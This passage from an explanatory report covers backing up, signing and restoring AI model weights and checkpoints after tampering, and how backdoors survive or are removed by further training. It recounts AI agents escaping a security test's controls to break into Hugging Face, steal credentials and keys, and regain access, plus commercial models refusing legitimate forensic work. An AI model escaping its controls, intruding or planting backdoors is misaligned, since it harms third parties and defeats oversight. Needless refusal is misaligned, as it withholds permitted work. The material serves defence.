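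| 90 days | 86% |
| 180 days | 98% |

Real schedules can be much shorter. Railway's *Backups* says the service keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Under the same assumption, a customer who uses only the daily schedule would have a clean copy at most about 12 per cent of the time. Adding the monthly schedule makes the oldest copy 59 to 89 days old and raises the chance to between 73 and 86 per cent.

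The exponential assumption is probably too optimistic for models, because a well-hidden backdoor may be no easier to find after six months than on the first day. Suppose that one in five alterations is of this kind, with a mean dwell time of a year. Keeping backups for 180 days would then leave a clean copy only 86 per cent of the time. According to the intern's colleagues, the interference at ByteDance went on for months, so 30 days of backups would not have reached back to its start.

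A finished model is easier to back up because it doesn't change. The company can keep one signed copy of each release indefinitely, and restoring it loses no work. Timing matters more for data that keeps changing, such as training checkpoints and agent memory. Even if a clean copy exists, restoring it discards every legitimate change made since it was saved.

More frequent backups reduce that loss but cost more. In an example from Cawthra and colleagues, a company that backs up every morning and is attacked at the end of the day loses a full day's transactions. On a training cluster with 512 GPUs, losing a day means repeating 12,288 GPU-hours of work. NIST's recovery guide suggests backing up active files more often than dormant ones. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year, so that there are both recent copies and a long history.

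### What to save besides the weights

Resuming training requires much more saved data than running a finished model. Adam, the usual training method, keeps two extra numbers for every weight: a running average of its recent gradients and another of their squares. These averages, called the optimiser state, determine how far each weight moves at the next step. Without them, the job would have to build them up again, and training would proceed differently than if it had not been interrupted.

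Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the size of each part of a checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion weights. It stores the weights and both averages at four bytes per number:

166.7 billion × 3 × 4 bytes ≈ 2,000 GB

The first three rows of this table come from that checkpoint. A full backup would also need the rest.

| Item | Size | What goes wrong without it |
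|---|---|---|
| Weights at full precision | 667 GB | There is no model to restore |
| Optimiser state | 1,334 GB | Training cannot continue as before |
| Position in the data, state of the random-number generator, and training configuration | Under 0.05 GB | Training may repeat or skip examples |
| Training data, in their original order | Varies | Nobody can repeat or continue the run |
| Code and software versions | Usually small | New software may read the files differently |
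| Tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and other serving configuration | Usually a few megabytes | The weights load but the system behaves differently |
| Signed manifests and public keys | Kilobytes | Nobody can check the restored files |

Other estimates are similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, which is also 12 bytes per weight. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lists 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimiser state for a model with 13 billion weights.

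Keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year means storing about 42 checkpoints, or 84 TB for the model studied by Tao and colleagues. Keeping all of them at three separate sites would take about 250 TB in total. Once training is over, the company can save space by keeping only the weights, which take up 333 GB at two bytes each, a common format for running models.

The public keys that engineers use to check backups are easy to forget. If an intruder has replaced a key on the company's servers, engineers may accept files that the intruder signed. The company should therefore keep a copy of its public keys somewhere the servers cannot write to.

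### Signing and test restores

The best time to sign a backup is when the company creates it. If the program that saves a checkpoint hashes the data while they are still in memory, the company can detect later changes by checking the file against that hash. If the program hashes the stored file an hour later, an intruder could alter the file first, and the company would then sign the altered version. Nobody who can write to the backup store should have access to the signing key.

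A signature doesn't show that a backup will work. In *Offline backups in an online world*, an NCSC article, James L (2019) advises testing backups regularly. For a model, engineers can restore the files to an isolated machine, check the hashes, run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with those recorded earlier. For a training checkpoint, they can also resume training for a few hundred steps and check whether the model's error follows the original log.

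The test should include the hardware the company would use in an emergency, which may be a smaller rented cluster if it has lost its own. Tao and colleagues designed their checkpoints so that a job can resume with its work divided differently among the GPUs, as a smaller cluster would require, but they report no measurements of such a restore.

A test also shows how long recovery takes. Copying a 2,000 GB checkpoint takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second and almost two days at 100 megabits per second. NIST points out that a machine that no longer starts may first need its operating system and backup software reinstalled. The company should keep copies of both offline too.

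### Every copy is another copy to steal

Keeping more copies makes a model harder to destroy but easier to steal. To destroy it, an attacker has to reach every copy, whereas a thief needs only one. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy and a 1 per cent chance of letting a thief take it, all independent of one another:

| Number of sites | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
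|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.97% |

With these numbers, the third site reduces the risk of total loss by about a quarter of a percentage point and adds almost a full point to the risk of theft. A company that fears theft more than loss might reasonably stop at two sites. Keeping 42 checkpoints instead of ten at one site adds much less theft risk than adding a site does, because a thief who gets in can probably take any of them.

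Keeping backups at an outside site adds its own risks. In October 2026, intruders broke into a provider that hosts servers for Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, and reached tens of thousands of the company's files. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that intruders in an earlier breach used the company's own credentials and in some cases obtained datasets and partly built models. The report does not say that any of these files were backups, but a backup with the same provider or behind the same credentials would have been exposed to the same intruders.

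Encrypting each backup reduces the conflict, since a thief then needs the key as well as the files, and a 32-byte key is far easier to guard in several places than 2,000 GB of checkpoints. But if all the copies use the same key, losing it makes them all unreadable, just as a stolen credential can lead to the loss of every copy. NCSC suggests writing the master key on paper and keeping it in a safe. A company can also split the key between five people so that any three can reconstruct it.

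None of this applies to the weights of an openly released model, because they are already public. Anyone who downloaded the original files has a possible backup, and if the developer still has the signed manifest and a trusted copy of the public key, it can check whether a returned copy is genuine.

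## Recovering after tampering

A good backup is useful only once a company has shut the intruder out and knows which copy to restore. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into the systems behind its site, Hugging Face had to find out whether anyone had altered its users' models.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were OpenAI's own models, which got past the controls on a security test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. They were active in those systems for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

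In that time the agents gained several ways to make changes. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents also ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that they gained write access to the company's source code and stole a key for signing access tokens.

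| Target | Access the agents gained | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Users' models and datasets | Write access through users' credentials | No evidence of tampering |
| Source code | Write access | No unauthorised change released |
| Container images (packaged programs) and software packages | A possible route through the source code | Hashes matched the expected values |
| Internal database | Read access | No sign of writing |

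In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face says it closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch and replaced network keys, cloud keys, database credentials and token-signing keys, even for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed. Replacing the signing keys was essential because anyone who holds one can make new tokens faster than the company can cancel old ones.

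### What "no evidence of tampering" rests on

The July 16 disclosure reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users host on the site). The later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states more firmly that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages apart from five datasets the agents accessed. The agents did write to some public datasets, which they used to pass commands and store stolen data, so the finding presumably concerns other people's content.

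Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions by matching its own platform's logs with the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine they had taken over. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) describes both companies' accounts as "reconstructions built from what the intrusion left behind in logging systems". If nothing in the logs shows an altered model, there may have been no alteration, or one may have left no entry, or the investigators may not have recognised it. They nearly missed most of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded them, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the total, according to noze.

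A change made with a user's own token is especially easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary update by the owner. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This advice was useful because the owner is often the only person who can tell a genuine update from a false one.

The more likely a search was to detect tampering, the stronger the evidence when it finds none. If the logs would reveal four out of five alterations, finding none cuts the odds of tampering to a fifth of what they were, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Comparing a file's hash with a trusted one would reveal practically any alteration, so a match is enough to conclude that the file is unaltered.

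Hugging Face ran this stronger check on its container images and packages. The check is convincing as long as the expected hashes were stored where the agents could not change them. Checking every public model the same way would require a hash of each file, recorded before the intrusion and kept outside Hugging Face. The site displays hashes for large files, but an intruder with enough access to the platform might be able to change those too. Developers who kept their original files can still check their own models, and anyone with a trusted hash from before July can check the matching file.

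noze says the review of source code found no unauthorised commits or branches, but according to OpenAI an agent changed a private repository and proposed the change for merging. Hugging Face's systems never released the change, and the branch no longer exists. Both accounts can be right if the review concerned what remained or what reached users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that the absence of an unauthorised release does not mean the agents lacked the access to make one.

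Hugging Face is probably right that nobody tampered with the public models. The agents wanted test answers, and altering a model would not have helped them. The same search of the logs would be much less reassuring if an intruder had wanted to plant a backdoor.

### A recovery sequence

Suppose the software company discovers on 1 September that its coding model contains a backdoor. It can take the model offline at once. The rest of the recovery should go in this order:

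1. Stop writes. The company makes its model storage read-only, cancels the credentials it knows are stolen, and pauses automatic releases and the deletion of old backups. Until it does this, the intruder can alter more files and the last clean backup may expire.
2. Preserve evidence. It copies the altered files, the logs and, where possible, the contents of memory. Rebuilding a machine destroys all of these.
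3. Date the first bad change. The date determines which backups are clean, which derived models are suspect and which machines need attention.
4. Rebuild the machines from trusted installation files. If the company issued new keys first, a compromised machine could pass them to the intruder.
5. Replace keys, including signing keys. If the company restored the model first, the intruder could use an old key to overwrite it again.
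6. Restore and verify. The company checks the backup against a manifest from before the first bad change, then issues it under a new release number so that servers accept it.
7. Watch. It keeps comparing the live files with the trusted hashes, and looks for any use of the old credentials.

Working out when the change was made can be slow if the intruder took many actions. Hugging Face could not reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, so it used AI. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

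### Why restoring first fails

If the company restored version 2 at 9 a.m. and left everything else until the afternoon, an intruder whose token still worked could put the backdoored model back by 9.30. The restoration might also overwrite the altered files, and then nobody could study the backdoor or work out when it first appeared. Without that date, the company might have chosen a backup that already contained the backdoor.

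OpenAI's side of the July incident shows how stolen keys can undo a recovery. On 13 July, agents stole the key that one of its internal package servers used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key among files left on the server, signed a new token and regained administrator access. They could do this without leaving a hidden program running, so keeping them out required changing the key, not just removing such programs.

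A company that rebuilds from a cache the intruder could write to may reinstall the intruder's software. Agents had replaced a trusted container image in the same server's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run the false image, but a program restarted from that cache could have loaded it.

Preserving evidence helped connect the two investigations. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had saved from an outside account used by the agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

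Even a recovery in the right order can leave a second vulnerability unfixed. OpenAI dealt with an earlier compromise of the package server on 5 and 6 July. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents began exploiting a different flaw in the server the next day.

### Finding the last clean checkpoint

If the company hashed each daily backup of a finished model when the backup was made, an engineer can easily find the date of the change. The hashes should all equal the one in the approved manifest. If they match through 9 June but not from 10 June onward, the 9 June backup is the last clean one. The engineer then hashes that backup again to make sure nobody has altered it since.

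If nobody stored the hashes, the engineer can compute them now. Hashing all 180 backups gives a complete history and takes only about two and a half hours, at 48 seconds for each 16 GB backup. A binary search would need at most eight checks, but it assumes that the model stayed altered once the intruder had changed it. It could miss the first change if the intruder installed the backdoor for a week, removed it and put it back later.

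Checkpoints from a training run are harder to judge because each one is supposed to be different. The company can only compare each file with the hash recorded when the job saved it:

| Checkpoint | Does the file match its recorded hash? | Safe to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Step 20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Step 30,000 | No | No |
| Step 40,000 | Yes | Depends on whether the job reloaded step 30,000 |
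| Step 50,000 | Yes | Depends on the same thing |

The newest file with a matching hash, step 50,000, may not be safe to restore. Suppose the training job crashed at step 31,000 and restarted from the altered checkpoint. The later checkpoints would then descend from the intruder's weights, but their hashes would still match because the job saved them normally. The last clean checkpoint would be step 20,000.

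If the job never restarted, it kept using the weights in memory, so the alteration affected only the file and did not affect step 50,000. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a log of every restart that includes the hash of the checkpoint the job loaded.

### When the corruption came through the training data

Stored hashes don't reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. The model learned from the poisoned examples and was saved correctly, so every checkpoint matches its hash. The same is true if somebody altered the training code, as an intern reportedly did at ByteDance.

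The company instead has to find out when the job first read the bad data. If one bad file entered the run at step 23,400, and the saved records of the job's position in the data confirm this, the checkpoint at step 20,000 is clean. But trainers usually shuffle their data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run of 100,000 steps, the job will on average reach the first of them at about:

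100,000 / 251 ≈ step 398

By step 10,000 the model will have read about 25 of the poisoned documents. Those may be too few to create a working backdoor, but the company has no simple way of knowing. It would have to either remove the documents and restart training, or accept some risk and continue from an early checkpoint. If it can't identify the documents, restarting would reproduce the problem.

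### Models made from the altered one

The coding model may have descendants by the time anyone discovers the backdoor. If an intruder altered it on 10 June, the company has to check everything made from it between then and 1 September:

| Derived model | Date | What it may have inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit version | 3 June | Nothing, because the source was still clean |
| Another four-bit version | 20 June | Probably the backdoor |
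| Version fine-tuned for a client | 2 July | Possibly the backdoor |
| Small model distilled from the coding model's answers | August | Whatever appeared in the answers |

Fine-tuning a tampered model does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which backdoors in poisoned weights still worked after users fine-tuned the model for their own tasks. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that backdoors made by editing weights directly could also survive fine-tuning.

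Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so contamination can reach it only through those outputs. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably not pass to the student, because the teacher's answers are unlikely to include triggered ones. A political slant that affects every answer would pass much more easily. Attackers can also target distillation itself. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in which poisoned material seen by a teacher led the student to learn a backdoor that sent out private data.

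To make descendants traceable, each model's record should give the hash of its source at the moment somebody loaded it. "Made from release 3" is not enough, because the clean and altered files carried the same label. With the hashes recorded, the company can search for every model made from the bad file and remake each one from the clean source. This takes minutes for the four-bit version, but the distilled model also requires collecting new answers. The company should also publish the bad hash, because outsiders may have made copies it doesn't know about.

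Even inside one company, finding every related model takes time. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the family of research models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was shut down and their weights locked away. Two days later it stopped training and running models derived from the main one, and on 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI was worried about the models' behavior and had no reason to suspect tampering, but a company looking for models derived from a tampered one would have to do the same kind of search.

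### Four ways to repair a model

If a clean copy is available, restoring all the weights is usually best. This gives the company back exactly the files it approved, but it cannot remove a backdoor that was already in those files.

Reverting only the changed weights makes sense when the company wants to keep legitimate work done since the tampering. Suppose a weight was 0.12, the intruder changed it to 0.50, and later fine-tuning moved it to 0.47. The intruder added 0.38, so subtracting that from the current value gives 0.09, which keeps the fine-tuning's change of −0.03. But the fine-tuning might have moved the weight differently if it had started from 0.12, and other weights may have adjusted to the altered one, so the result is a new, untested model. Reverting is exact only if nothing else has changed, and in that case restoring the whole file gives the same result.

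The remaining methods are to train the behaviour away or to train a new model. Their costs are far apart. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so for a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500,000 hours to train the model from scratch, but only about 20 minutes to fine-tune it on 10 million tokens.

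| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost for this model | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | A clean copy | Copying 16 GB | The exact files approved earlier |
| Revert changed weights | Clean and altered copies | Copying, subtraction and new tests | Removal of the known edit, but not of its effects on later training |
| Fine-tune the behaviour away | Suitable examples | 20 GPU-minutes, plus tests | Nothing |
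| Retrain from the start | Clean data and code | 500,000 GPU-hours, plus tests | No link to the altered weights |

Retraining is usually too expensive for the largest models, and it produces a different model that the company has to evaluate from scratch. Fine-tuning the tampered model is therefore tempting for anyone without a clean copy, and researchers have studied how well this works.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

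The best-known early evidence suggests that safety training can leave backdoors in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then put them through safety training. As Huang and colleagues recount, some of the behaviour persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, in which case a defender would see fewer failures in tests and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that one of the surviving backdoors made a model write insecure code, which is what the software company would worry about.

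Some backdoors are easier to remove than others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of new safety training, while those with longer triggers kept working after several. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which kind they have. Attackers can also design a backdoor to last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* cites a 2025 finding that persistent poisoning can survive later training, and two 2026 methods that explicitly aim for this.

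Lin and colleagues described an indirect way to remove an unknown backdoor in 2025. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this removes the unknown backdoor too. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in simulated tasks such as banking and office work. The original backdoors had triggers such as a language or the name of a city, and made the model transfer money, delete files or send out data.

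Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. Some of the others survived in full or in part. In some cases, the attacker's trigger phrase now set off the new backdoor's action instead of the original one.

Training the model to ignore the new trigger removed most of the backdoors that remained. After both steps, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The researchers tried two versions of the last step. Teaching the model to carry on with the user's task succeeded in 21 of 22 runs, and teaching it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action succeeded in 14 of 18. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. The first version lowered the model's success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

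An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting another as a defence erased only about 36 per cent of them. After the defender removed the added backdoor, the success rates of 19 of the 21 original backdoors fell below 5 per cent.

These results are much more encouraging than those of the sleeper-agent study, but they are hard for a defender to rely on. Huang and colleagues knew the original triggers and could test whether they still worked. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its model is one of the 35 successes or the five failures. All the experiments also used the same fairly small model, with backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A direct edit like Lazarus may respond differently. The researchers also found traces of the old trigger in one repaired model's internal activity, although the model no longer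 acted on it.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in three families of models whose backdoors came from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, or from a continuation of it. Training a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress others that the researchers had not targeted. The approach therefore isn't limited to backdoors added by fine-tuning, but there is no guarantee that it will suppress untargeted triggers.

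*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) observes that existing defences have not been shown to remove backdoors consistently across different models and attacks. It proposes editing the weights so that they can no longer push the model's internal state in a direction associated with the backdoor. In two dimensions, if that direction is straight up, a push of 3 to the right and 4 up becomes a push of 3 to the right. This edit takes little compute, but it works only as well as the defender's estimate of the direction, and it may damage useful behaviour that depends on the same direction.

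Anyone with a clean copy should therefore restore it instead of trying to train a backdoor away. Further training is worth trying when no clean copy exists, as with a volunteer's fine-tune whose original files have disappeared. Users should still treat the retrained model as suspect and give it no access to credentials or payments, because a backdoor that survived could misuse them.
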